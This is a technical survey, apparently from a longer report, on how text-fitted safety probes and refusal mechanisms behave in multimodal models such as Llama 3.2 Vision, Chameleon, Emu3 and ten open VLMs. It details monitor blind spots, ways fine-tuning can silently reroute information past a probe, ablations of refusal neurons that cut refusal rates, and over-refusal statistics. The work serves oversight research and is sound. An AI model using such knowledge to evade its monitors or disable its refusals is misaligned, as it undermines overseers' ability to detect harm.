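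Meta says in *Llama 3.2* (2024) that it deliberately left the language model's parameters unchanged, and calls the result a "drop-in replacement" for Llama 3.1. If so, an overseer could use a Llama 3.1 probe on the vision model without changing it. However, IBM's *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx* reports slightly better text scores than for Llama 3.1, and identical weights should give identical scores under the same test conditions. A Hugging Face page shows how to extract the text model by removing the cross-attention layers, which it says take effect only when there is an image. It describes the remaining model as identical to Llama 3.1 except for eight extra vocabulary entries, but its code confirms only that the parameters have the same names, not the same values. Comparing the values directly would take minutes and would settle the question before an overseer reuses the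 probe.

A probe's layer number also has to be updated, because the added layers shift the numbering. According to GitCode's *Hugging Face Transformers 中的 Mllama*, a guide to the code, the default positions of the cross-attention layers are 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 38, counting from 0. Five of them come before the text model's original layer 20, which becomes layer 25. A probe left at layer 20 would read the wrong layer and still return plausible-looking scores.

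Later fine-tuning can end the guarantee. By default, the recipe in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.2 Vision Models* adds small trained matrices to every linear layer of the language model. The default in PyTorch's *lora_llama3_2_vision_11b* keeps the text layers frozen and adapts only the encoder and the layers that connect it to the language model. If two companies fine-tuned the same model on the same data but used different recipes, a text probe might need refitting for only one of them.

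### What a probe can and cannot read

When a user sends Llama 3.2 Vision the photograph of two cleaning products and asks "What happens if I mix these?", a probe has only the question and the formatting tokens around it to read. Methods that look up the nearest words for each image token, such as LatentLens, can't be used as intended because the sequence contains no image tokens. They could be applied to the text positions, but would not show which part of the picture contains the hazard.

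A probe before the first cross-attention layer gives the question the same score whether the image shows bleach and ammonia or two bottles of juice. For this question, its coverage equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. This limitation affects only the first few layers of Llama 3.2 Vision. In Flamingo, it affects only the initial word embeddings, because the first cross-attention block comes before the first language layer.

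After the first half of a Flamingo block, a linear probe's score is

*s*(*x*′) = *s*(*x*) + tanh(*a*) · *w* · CrossAttn(*x*, *v*).

The last term is the picture's direct contribution at that block. Suppose the question scores 0 without a picture and the threshold is 2.33. The photograph then sets off the alarm only if it adds at least 2.33 along the probe's direction *w*. If the model encodes "corrosive chemicals" along some other direction, the probe misses it, even though the vector it reads contains that information.

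An overseer can easily measure the picture's contribution over the whole network by running the same prompt with and without the picture and comparing the scores at each text position. The comparison is cleaner in a cross-attention model than in an adapter model, where removing the picture would also remove hundreds of positions and renumber the rest. It would show directly whether a harmless photograph changes the score as much as a dangerous one.

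A probe in the middle of the network can also miss image details that enter later, because the eight cross-attention layers are spread throughout it. Each new token of the answer can attend to the image again, so the prompt's last token may not hold everything the model will use. The same is true of adapter models, where later tokens can attend back to the image tokens.

The encoder's output is the only place that holds all the information about the picture at once. A new probe there could look for hazardous objects, but a probe fitted on text could not, because the encoder's vectors have a different length and have not been through the language model. The encoder also doesn't receive the user's question, so its output is the same whether the user asks how to store the bottles in the picture or how to mix their contents.

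### What the design costs in capability

Comparisons between published models usually confound architecture with data and size. Dai and colleagues, at NVIDIA, avoided this by building an adapter model and a cross-attention model from the same 72-billion-parameter language model, frozen encoder and training data. They trained the language model in both during the final fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned a cross-attention version with the language model frozen, which is closer to Meta's approach.

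| Benchmark | Adapter, language model trained | Cross-attention, language model trained | Cross-attention, language model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, college-level questions with images | 59.7 | 57.4 | 54.4 |
| MathVista, mathematics with images | 65.2 | 64.6 | 60.6 |
| VQAv2, questions about photographs | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| ChartQA, charts | 86.0 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| DocVQA, scanned documents | 92.6 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
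| OCRBench, reading text in images | 853 | 828 | 722 |

Using cross-attention makes almost no difference for ordinary photographs, but it makes the model worse at reading documents and charts, and freezing the language model worsens this further. This matters for oversight as well as for users, because a model that cannot read the small print on a bottle may not recognise that the contents are dangerous.

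The cross-attention design trains much faster than the adapter design. With a 34-billion-parameter language model, Dai and colleagues processed 50.6 examples a second using cross-attention and 28.8 using the adapter, because the cross-attention sequence contained 1,024 tokens instead of 2,816. They also built a hybrid that puts a small thumbnail of the image into the sequence and brings in the detailed tiles through cross-attention. It had the best MMMU score of the three, 60.2, but was no better than pure cross-attention on documents. A tool that read only the hybrid's image positions would get the thumbnail, in which small lettering may be illegible.

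Meta's results suggest that the loss on documents is avoidable. Its experimental 70-billion-parameter model, with cross-attention and a frozen language model, scored 92.2 on DocVQA, nearly matching NVIDIA's adapter. Meta also trained the image encoder, on billions of image-text pairs, and used a different language model, so the comparison is not controlled. NVIDIA's results conflict with Flamingo's finding that freezing gives better scores. One likely reason is that NVIDIA mixed high-quality text into the fine-tuning data, which kept the model from forgetting. Its cross-attention model gained 2.5 points on text benchmarks over the original language model.

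Keeping the language model frozen is no longer an advantage specific to cross-attention. In 2024, Dai and colleagues wrote that freezing the language model in an adapter design leads to poor results because the adapter is too small. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports 71.4% on MMMU for a frozen text-only model with 743 billion parameters and an adapter of only about 50 million. Some abilities missing from the training data, such as comparing two images, did not appear at any size. But a developer who wants text probes to keep working can now choose either cross-attention or an adapter design, at least with a very large language model.

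### Recognising the picture too late

The layer at which a model recognises what is in a picture affects both what it can do with the information and where to probe for it. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with factual questions. A model might be shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in. The study kept a question only if the model could first name what the picture showed. It then compared the model's answer with that of the text-only language model it was built on, which was given the name in words. Each pair of models answered 1,000 such questions.

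| Model | Design, in the paper's terms | Correct from text | Correct from an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | Adapter | 41% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% |
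| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Native | 46% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Native | 40% | 40% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse from images than from text. "Native" means trained end to end on multimodal data from the start. The paper names no separate text model for the five native models, so their text scores presumably come from the same model. The amount of training on images seems to matter at least as much as the design, since Qwen2.5-VL, an adapter model that Alibaba trained on over 4 trillion multimodal tokens, lost little or nothing. Llama 3.2 Vision lost five points, which is more than sampling error would usually produce but well below the 11 to 18 points that the LLaVA models lost. It was the only cross-attention model in the test,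 so its result is weak evidence about the design in general.

To find the cause, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name or the image and estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. The text models relied on the early layers at the name's tokens, where feed-forward networks retrieve facts about the named entity, and on the middle-to-late layers at the last token. When working from images, the three LLaVA models they examined used only the later layers, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both.

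Linear probes gave matching results. They were trained at each layer to identify which of 50 kinds of object an image showed, using the activations at the question's tokens. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones, while in Gemma and Qwen it was high throughout. So a LLaVA model recognises the glacier only after the layers that would have retrieved "Argentina" have run.

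The causal test partly supports this account. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that it got wrong but its text model got right. They copied the text model's early feed-forward outputs for the name into the LLaVA model, at the position where they estimated it would help most. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, while copying to a random position corrected 16%. The early layers clearly matter, but about two-thirds of the errors remained.

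None of these internal experiments included Llama 3.2 Vision, so the following points about cross-attention are inferences. The design has no image tokens where early layers could retrieve facts, and the question's tokens receive no information from the picture until the first added cross-attention layer. Recognition may need several of these layers. A safety probe should therefore probably read a later layer for images than for text, after several of the added layers, and an overseer should compare several depths before choosing one. The layer that works best on text is a poor guide, because when the input is text, the word "bleach" is available from the first layer.

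Late recognition could also affect what a probe can find. The model has to recall that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas, just as it has to recall the location of a glacier. If it recognises the bottles too late, its activations may contain "bleach" and "ammonia" but never "toxic gas". A probe for danger would then detect nothing, which would accurately reflect the model's state, while a probe for the chemicals could still raise an alarm. This is also an inference, since the experiments tested ordinary facts.

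Most of the models did better when asked to reason in writing before answering. Llama 3.2 Vision rose from 31% to 40% on images, and its text model from 36% to 42%, which cut the gap from five points to two. This is likely because a name the model has written out passes through the early layers as ordinary text.

### The same task through different components

A text probe depends on the model handling a dangerous request in much the same way whether it arrives as text or as an image. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, measured how far this holds for five simple tasks, such as counting objects and judging the mood of a scene, each with a text version and an image version. For each version, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that accounted for over 80% of the model's performance.

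The study covered Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B, none of which uses cross-attention. On average, the text and image circuits for a task shared only 18% of their components. After correcting for chance, the overlap was close to zero where the model processed the text or image data itself, 12% at the words of the question and 38% at the last token.

Different components can do the same job, so the researchers also swapped parts of the circuits between the two versions. Swapping the parts at the question and at the last token hardly affected performance, but swapping those at the data positions reduced it to the level of randomly chosen components. The model therefore processes a picture of five bananas quite differently from a list of five bananas, but the components that process the question and produce the answer are interchangeable.

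For probes, the swap matters more than the low overlap. A probe on the activation after a whole layer reads the sum of what all components have written, so it can work even if different heads supplied the information. A probe on one head's output can fail on images, because that head may take part only when the input is text. This might help explain why the per-head probes that Li and colleagues fitted on LLaVA-1.5 did so badly on images. There is also some reason for optimism about cross-attention models, because their sequence omits the positions where text and images differed most and keeps the question and the answer. But the tasks tested were not safety tasks, and the added layers might introduce the same differences in another way.

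Nikankin and colleagues also found that image activations came to resemble the matching text only in later layers, after the model had already moved information to other positions. Copying the later image activations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between images and text. Venhoff and colleagues tried a similar method on their LLaVA models and corrected only 13% of the errors, fewer than they corrected by copying text activations to random positions. The two results are compatible, because Nikankin and colleagues also found little benefit on factual recall, where their gains were smallest, at 0.3 to 2.4 points.

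### A missing experiment

A limited search found no published test of safety probes on a cross-attention model. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) distinguished harmful from harmless answers under image attacks, but on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4V, which use other designs. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) included Llama 3.2 11B and two adapter models, but it studied how models understand charts. Meta released a separate guard model, Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, to check prompts that contain images.

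Most of what the experiment needs already exists. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes for harmful content on Llama 3.1 8B, the text model underneath Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. On three text benchmarks, the probes reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The probes read only the final layer, which in the vision model comes after all the cross-attention layers, so no image information could enter after that point. The paper leaves other modalities to future work.

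A researcher could first run those probes on text alone in both models. The scores should match exactly if the weights do. The researcher could then add harmless pictures to the same text prompts and measure how far the scores move. Finally, they could put harmful requests in the pictures and compare the scores with those for the same requests written as text.

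## Chameleon and Emu3: models trained on images and text from the start

Llama 3.2 Vision and the adapter models were built from text-only language models, so an overseer can start from probes made for the original text model. Meta's Chameleon and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Emu3 have no such predecessor. Each was trained from scratch as a single network on images and text, and can produce both. Overseers therefore have to fit any text tool on the model's own text activations. Whether that tool also works on images depends on how training arranged the image and text activations.

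### Turning a picture into codes

Both models rely on an image tokenizer, a separate network that its developers train first. The tokenizer's encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors and matches each vector *z* to the nearest entry in a learned codebook:

*k* = argminⱼ ‖*z* − *e*ⱼ‖².

Only the entry's number, *k*, goes into the main model's sequence. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon's design, reports that Chameleon's tokenizer turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192. *Emu3* (2024) describes a finer grid of 4,096 codes from a codebook of 32,768.

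A choice among 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so Chameleon receives about 1,700 bytes for a picture whose raw pixels take up 786,000. Emu3 receives about 7,700. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) calls the tokenizer the bottleneck of this design because it discards information before the main network receives anything. As with an adapter, tools that read the main network can't recover lost detail, such as the small print on a bottle. An overseer can check what survived by using the tokenizer's decoder to turn the codes back into a picture.

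Emu3's tokenizer learned to reproduce how pictures and videos look. Unlike CLIP, it wasn't trained to match pictures with words, so one of its codes is more likely to stand for a grey-blue gradient than for "bottle". The main network has to learn to recognize a bottle from a group of codes.

### One network that predicts both

The main network treats the codes as extra vocabulary. Emu3's vocabulary has 184,622 entries, and its network is otherwise an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. A training example might contain a caption, a marker that opens the image, the image's resolution in plain text, the codes with a line-break marker between rows, and a marker that closes the image. In some examples the caption comes after the image, so the model also learns to describe images.

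Training minimises the usual next-token loss over the whole sequence:

*L* = −Σₜ *λ*ₜ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *λ*ₜ is 1 for text and 0.5 for image codes. The lower weight stops the thousands of codes in each picture from dominating. Chameleon learned in much the same way, from about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024).

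The network therefore has to predict the next piece of the picture at nearly every image position. At the end-of-image token, it has to predict what follows the picture, which is often a word.

### Separate regions for text and images

Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, compared Chameleon and Emu3 with four models built on pretrained language models. LLaVA-OneVision (a successor of LLaVA-1.5) and Pixtral output only text, while Janus and VILA-U can also generate images. Emu3 was released in separate versions for generating and understanding images, so the researchers fine-tuned the generating version to do both. They call a model "native" only if it was trained from scratch on both images and text and can output both.

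The researchers first measured the cosine similarity between image and text activations at every layer, using 10,000 captioned pictures. In both the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Chameleon, the median stayed below 0.10 at every layer, meaning the image and text activations were nearly at right angles. In Emu3, the median started at about 0.2 and fell to 0 in the last layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and the other three models showed a similar rise. When the researchers grouped the activations by density, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only text or only images, while the late layers of the other models had mixed clusters.

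In a separate experiment, *Mixture-of-Transformers* (2024) found the same separation in a 7-billion-parameter Chameleon-style model that handled speech as well as text and images. Each modality occupied its own region of activation space in all four layers examined, both 4% of the way through training and at the end.

So a shared vocabulary and joint training are not enough to bring the modalities together. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that adding new tokens to a language model's vocabulary keeps the gap between modalities small at every layer, but it studies DNA sequences added to a model that had already learned text.

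### Blocking one token

If pictures and words occupy separate regions, information has to pass between them somewhere. To find where, Serra and colleagues used 10,000 pictures of animals, each followed by the words "This animal is a". In layers 2 to 6 of Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40 to 50% of the attention from text positions to the image part of the prompt. In the middle and final layers, the last image code received 66 to 86% of that attention.

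The amount of attention a token received was a poor guide to how much image content it carried. The researchers took each picture's 30 nearest neighbours in activation space and checked how many showed the same kind of animal. For the end-of-image token, the share rose above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3, while for Chameleon's heavily attended last code it was near zero. The ordinary image positions contained information about the animal in early layers but gradually lost it after layer 10, whereas in LLaVA-OneVision they kept it throughout.

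The researchers then stopped text positions from attending to the end-of-image token in one condition, and to any of the image positions before it in the other. The table shows scores for captioning MS-COCO photographs and for answering questions about photographs from VQAv2.

| Model | Captions, normal | Captions, end token blocked | Captions, image positions blocked | Questions, normal | Questions, end token blocked | Questions, image positions blocked |
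|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.47 | 0.01 | Not reported | 0.59 | 0.39 | Not reported |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Pixtral | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Janus | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| VILA-U | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

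When researchers blocked the end-of-image token, Chameleon-7B lost over 90% of its captioning score, even though it could still attend to all 1,024 image codes. The four models built on language models lost almost none of their scores.

Emu3 fits the pattern less well than the paper's text suggests. Serra and colleagues write that its performance fell by roughly half across tasks. That is true for captions, but its score on questions fell by only 16%. Blocking the image positions lowered its question score more, by 26%. A likely reason is that a caption needs only the gist of a picture, while a question about a colour or a number needs detail that remains at the image positions. The question scores also include some guessing, since Pixtral and VILA-U still scored nearly 0.4 without access to the image positions. The experiment did not block both routes at once, which would have shown how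 much of Emu3's remaining score came from guessing.

A small drop in performance after blocking a route doesn't prove that the route was unused, because a second route may take over when the first one fails, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found in vision-language models. General disruption may also account for part of a large drop. Blocking Chameleon-7B's last image code lowered its captioning score from 0.48 to 0.32, even though that code holds almost no information about the animal.

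### Swapping the token

Activation patching avoids the second weakness because it replaces the token's content without cutting the connection. The researchers used ten pairs of animals, such as the hippopotamus and the jaguar, with 100 pictures of each. They ran the model on a picture of one animal and saved the end-of-image activation at one layer. They then inserted that activation at the same place while the model processed a picture of the other animal. All the image codes still came from the second picture.

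In about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, the model then rated the first animal as more likely than the one in the picture. The researchers also compared the model's whole distribution over next words, *q*, with the distribution *p* that the first picture normally produced, using

similarity = Σᵢ min(*q*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ),

which is 1 if the two are identical. It peaked at 0.86 in both sizes of Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision the swap had no measurable effect.

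This is the substitution test proposed earlier for the robots' and cars' interfaces. When the task is naming an animal, Chameleon nearly passes it at a single token that nobody designed as an interface. The swap worked only after about 30% of the network's depth (roughly layer 10 of 32). If the swap is made earlier, later layers can presumably gather information from the picture again and overwrite the inserted activation.

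### Consequences for a probe

Serra and colleagues tested no monitors, so the consequences for oversight are inferences. The encouraging one is that a new probe fitted on pictures has an obvious place to read, which should be the end-of-image token's activation from the middle layers onwards. In Chameleon, a probe that averages over all positions would give that token less than a thousandth of the weight, because each picture also contributes 1,024 codes.

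Such a probe would probably detect the gist of a picture better than its details. It might detect two bottles of cleaning product but miss the ingredient on a label that makes them dangerous to mix. Emu3's question-answering results suggest that the model could still identify the ingredient from the image positions.

For a probe fitted on text, separate regions are a bad sign, but a cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, warn that absolute similarities are hard to interpret in spaces with many dimensions, and instead compare matching pairs with mismatched ones. An invented example shows why. Suppose every text activation is the sum of a fixed vector *a* of length 10 and a content vector *c* of length 3, and every image activation is the sum of another fixed vector *b*, also of length 10, and the same *c* for the same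 content. If *a*, *b* and *c* are at right angles to one another, the cosine between a picture and its caption is

*c* · *c* / (‖*a* + *c*‖ ‖*b* + *c*‖) = 9/109 ≈ 0.08.

That would count as nearly orthogonal by the paper's measure, and each cluster would contain only one modality, even though the content is identical. A probe fitted on text would rank the pictures correctly, but its scores would shift by *w* · (*b* − *a*), so its threshold might be wrong.

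Nobody knows whether Chameleon resembles this example. The loss of information at its image positions after layer 10 suggests that it does not in the later layers, where a text probe applied to image codes would probably also fail at ranking. The probe is more likely to work at the text positions after the picture, where its input at least comes from the region it was fitted on. The paper does not specify which region the end-of-image token belongs to, so a text probe might work or fail there.

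One tempting remedy is to delete the direction that separates the two regions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, show that doing this inside the model would be a mistake. For Chameleon-7B they calculated the direction *v* from the average text embedding to the average image-code embedding and scaled it to length 1. They then removed it from the activations while the model worked on problems that contained only text:

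*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

At layer 5, this lowered accuracy on spatial navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. The same direction made almost no difference in LLaMA-7B, a text model with a similar structure. Chameleon evidently uses the direction when it reasons about space in words. An overseer could still remove it from a copy of the activations that only the probe reads.

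The displacement has to be calculated from real images. In the larger Chameleon model, Zhang and colleagues found that a direction taken from the embedding table had no effect, while one measured on images passed through the model's own tokenizer had a strong effect. An overseer who estimated the displacement from the embedding table might therefore correct the probe by the wrong amount.

### Why the bottleneck forms

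Serra and colleagues propose that three causes together separate images from text inside the model. A model that has to output both may keep them apart because they need different predictions. A model trained from scratch has no existing text representations for images to join. A low-level tokenizer's codes describe local appearance, which leaves a wide gap between a code and a word.

Comparing the six models can't show which of these causes is responsible. Janus and VILA-U generate images as well as text and have no bottleneck, so generating both is not enough by itself to cause one. But these two models also started from a pretrained language model and process input images with encoders that capture meaning, and either difference could explain why they have no bottleneck.

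Newer models combine the causes differently. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch to output text, images, video and sound, but it processes input pictures as continuous features, including semantic ones. Baidu chose these because compressing pictures into codes loses detail needed for understanding. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses a tokenizer trained only to reconstruct pixels, but adds the tokenizer's codes to an existing language model. The models in *More Than Seeing* are trained from scratch on raw patches and predict only text.

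| Model | Learns to predict images? | Trained from scratch? | Low-level image input? | Bottleneck at the end token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon and Emu3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though weaker in Emu3 |
| Janus and VILA-U | Yes | No | No | No |
| LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral | No | No | No | No |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Not in the study |
| Apertus 1.5 | Yes, in at least part of training | No | Yes | Not in the study |
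| *More Than Seeing* | No | Yes | Yes | Not in the study |

Each of the last three lacks one of the proposed causes, so repeating the blocking test on them would help show which causes are necessary. They also differ in size and data, so the comparison would not completely isolate the causes. Other recent models also depart from the original recipe. *Beyond Language Modeling* trained its models from scratch to generate images but kept a pretrained semantic encoder. *LongCat-Next* (2026) uses discrete codes for both understanding and generation, but takes them from a vision transformer. The model most similar to Emu3 is its successor, *Emu3.5* (2025), which was trained to predict text and images with a single objective on more than 10 trillion tokens.

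Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the first cause in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. They built models on a small pretrained language model, with a separate branch for images. When they trained the branch to understand pictures as well as generate them, its image features became more similar in structure to text features than when they trained it on generation alone. This fits the idea that generation by itself does little to align pictures with words. But their measure subtracts each modality's average before comparing, so it can't show whether the two regions moved closer together.

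Serra and colleagues also showed that the architecture does not make the bottleneck inevitable. They fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while blocking text positions from attending to the end-of-image token. The models learned to pass visual information through other tokens, and their scores with the token blocked approached their normal scores. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples did not remove the bottleneck.

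The researchers recommend this masking to make models more robust, since manipulating one token could otherwise change how the model interprets a picture. But following this advice may undermine a probe that reads that token, without any visible sign, because the information would take another route. An overseer would therefore need to check the probe's coverage and repeat the blocking and swapping tests after each round of fine-tuning.

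## Ten open models: refusing harmful text and harmful images

The experiments on Chameleon and Emu3 tested how models recognise animals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest comparison of how different designs handle refusals, in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They searched ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters for the neurons that cause a refusal, and tested whether the same neurons are involved when the harmful content is in an image. They class six of the models as adapted, meaning developers attached an image encoder to an existing language model, and four as natively multimodal. If native training made refusal work the same way for text and images, a text-side tool built on refusal should cover images better in those four models than in the six adapted ones.

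### Finding the neurons behind a refusal

A neuron here is a single number computed inside a layer, such as one output of the feed-forward network or of attention. Each model has about a million, too many to test individually, so the researchers began with linear probes. They ran 900 harmful and 900 harmless text requests through each model and kept the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it answered. They fitted probes to separate the two groups at the last token of the prompt, then picked the neurons that differed most between the groups. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and the researchers took the top 500 to the next step.

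A neuron can differ between the groups without affecting refusal. To test for an effect, Li and colleagues used patching, which replaces a neuron's value with its average on harmless requests while the model processes a harmful one. They measured the probability *P* that the answer would begin like one of 17 stock refusals, such as "I cannot". The effect of neuron *n* is

Δ*ₙ* = *P*(normal) − *P*(*n* held at its harmless average),

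averaged over 250 harmful requests. They also patched 300 control neurons, and confirmed a candidate only if its effect stood out clearly from theirs.

One pass of this search misses backup neurons, which can take over when another is disabled. The researchers therefore held all confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs and repeated the search, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in successive rounds.

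They repeated the procedure for images, using 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures. They paired every picture with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, so only the picture could make the prompt harmful. The image search also covered one more type of neuron than the text search.

### What the neurons do

The text search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total, and the image search found at most nine. Li and colleagues then switched off each set and tested the models on a second benchmark, built from 472 harmful requests. In the table, "Direct" means that the request is openly harmful in words, and its results are averaged over eight conditions with different pictures or none. "Picture only" means a harmful picture with the neutral request.

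| Model | Text neurons | Image neurons | Direct: refused | Direct: refused without text neurons | Picture only: refused | Picture only: refused without text neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 84.8% | 12.8% | 62.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 93.0% | 6.0% | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 98.3% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | 97.0% | 70.0% | 88.7% | 63.1% |
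| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 88.3% | 45.2% | 57.8% | 44.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 89.3% | 40.4% | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 98.3% | 90.3% | 93.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | 97.9% | 57.9% | 50.8% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 123 | 0 | 98.4% | 71.7% | 89.1% | 62.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 72.5% | 7.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Switching off the text neurons lowered refusal of direct requests by 43 percentage points on average, while switching off the image neurons changed it by about 1. When the harm was only in the picture, switching off the text neurons still lowered refusal by 20 points on average. Switching off the image neurons in that condition had no consistent effect, with changes ranging from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 24. General knowledge scores barely changed in the seven models tested, so the text neurons are fairly specific to refusal.

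In some models, though, the text neurons affect how a refusal is worded more than whether the model refuses. On a separate set of harmful text requests, Gemma 4 without its text neurons used stock refusal phrases 23.5 points less often, but its refusal rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell by only 2 points. The Qwen3.5 entries showed a similar pattern on text.

The shortage of image neurons is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's single image neuron accounted for 40 points of refusal on held-out pictures from the search collection, but none on the second benchmark. In that collection, 82.5% of the harmful pictures came from one dataset, BeaverTails-V, and the harmless pictures all came from different datasets. The neuron may therefore respond to something typical of BeaverTails-V pictures, the same kind of shortcut that made image-trained probes fail on new benchmarks. Searching a more varied collection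 might find neurons that work on a wider range of pictures.

The search can also find nothing when many neurons each contribute a little, because a neuron passes the test only if it stands out from the controls. Li and colleagues favour this explanation and call visual safety "diffuse" rather than absent. The explanation fits Gemma 4, which refused over 90% of the harmful search prompts although no image neuron passed. GLM's count of zero is weak evidence, because that model refused only 5.7% of those prompts.

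### Harmful pictures with harmless questions

When a harmful picture accompanied a harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused 41.6% of the time. The questions were picked at random from a general instruction set and had nothing to do with the pictures, so answering was usually the right response. The paper labels these figures over-refusal, and the low rates do not by themselves indicate a serious gap in safety.

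On average, the ten models refused the same questions 13.9% of the time with an ordinary photograph and 18.0% with harmful pictures, so the harmful content added only about 4 points. The other refusals may have nothing to do with safety. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusals from those in which a model declines because the picture doesn't contain the answer, which could easily happen when the question and picture are unrelated.

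The picture-only condition is a better test of whether a model reacts to visual harm. Nine models refused between 51% and 93% of those prompts, so most current models refuse harmful pictures fairly often when asked to assist. But Li's team gives no figures for harmless pictures with the neutral request, so some of these refusals could be false alarms.

All ten models refused more often, 62% to 100% of the time, when the picture showed the harmful request as printed words. Li and colleagues infer that the model reads the words and passes them to its text refusal pathway. That is plausible, but the harm is also clearer in a printed request than in a photograph.

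### Five directions against fifty

Li and colleagues also claim that text safety is concentrated in about five directions in activation space, while visual safety takes at least fifty. They calculated the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs at one layer, and removed the first *k* of them from the activations, much as other researchers removed a single direction from Chameleon's. They then counted stock refusal phrases, and compared the result with removing *k* random directions. The changes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points, were:

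| Directions removed | Text, chosen | Text, random | Images, chosen | Images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

Removing five directions lowers text refusal by only 5 points, and removing more adds little. Nearly all refusals remained, so the experiment can't show where most of text refusal is located. Later layers may have restored what the researchers removed.

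The image figures don't support the claim well either. Removing fifty random directions caused a 25-point drop, so the chosen fifty account for only 28 points beyond that. A single chosen direction accounts for 25 points, so by this measure, removing one direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has almost as much effect as removing fifty.

The effect grew between five and fifty directions in the other three models with image results, most steeply in Qwen3-VL-2B, where it rose from 7 to 42 points. But the paper gives no random comparison for these three models. All four models with image results are Qwen models from the adapted group, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether the pattern holds for native models.

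### How native the native models were

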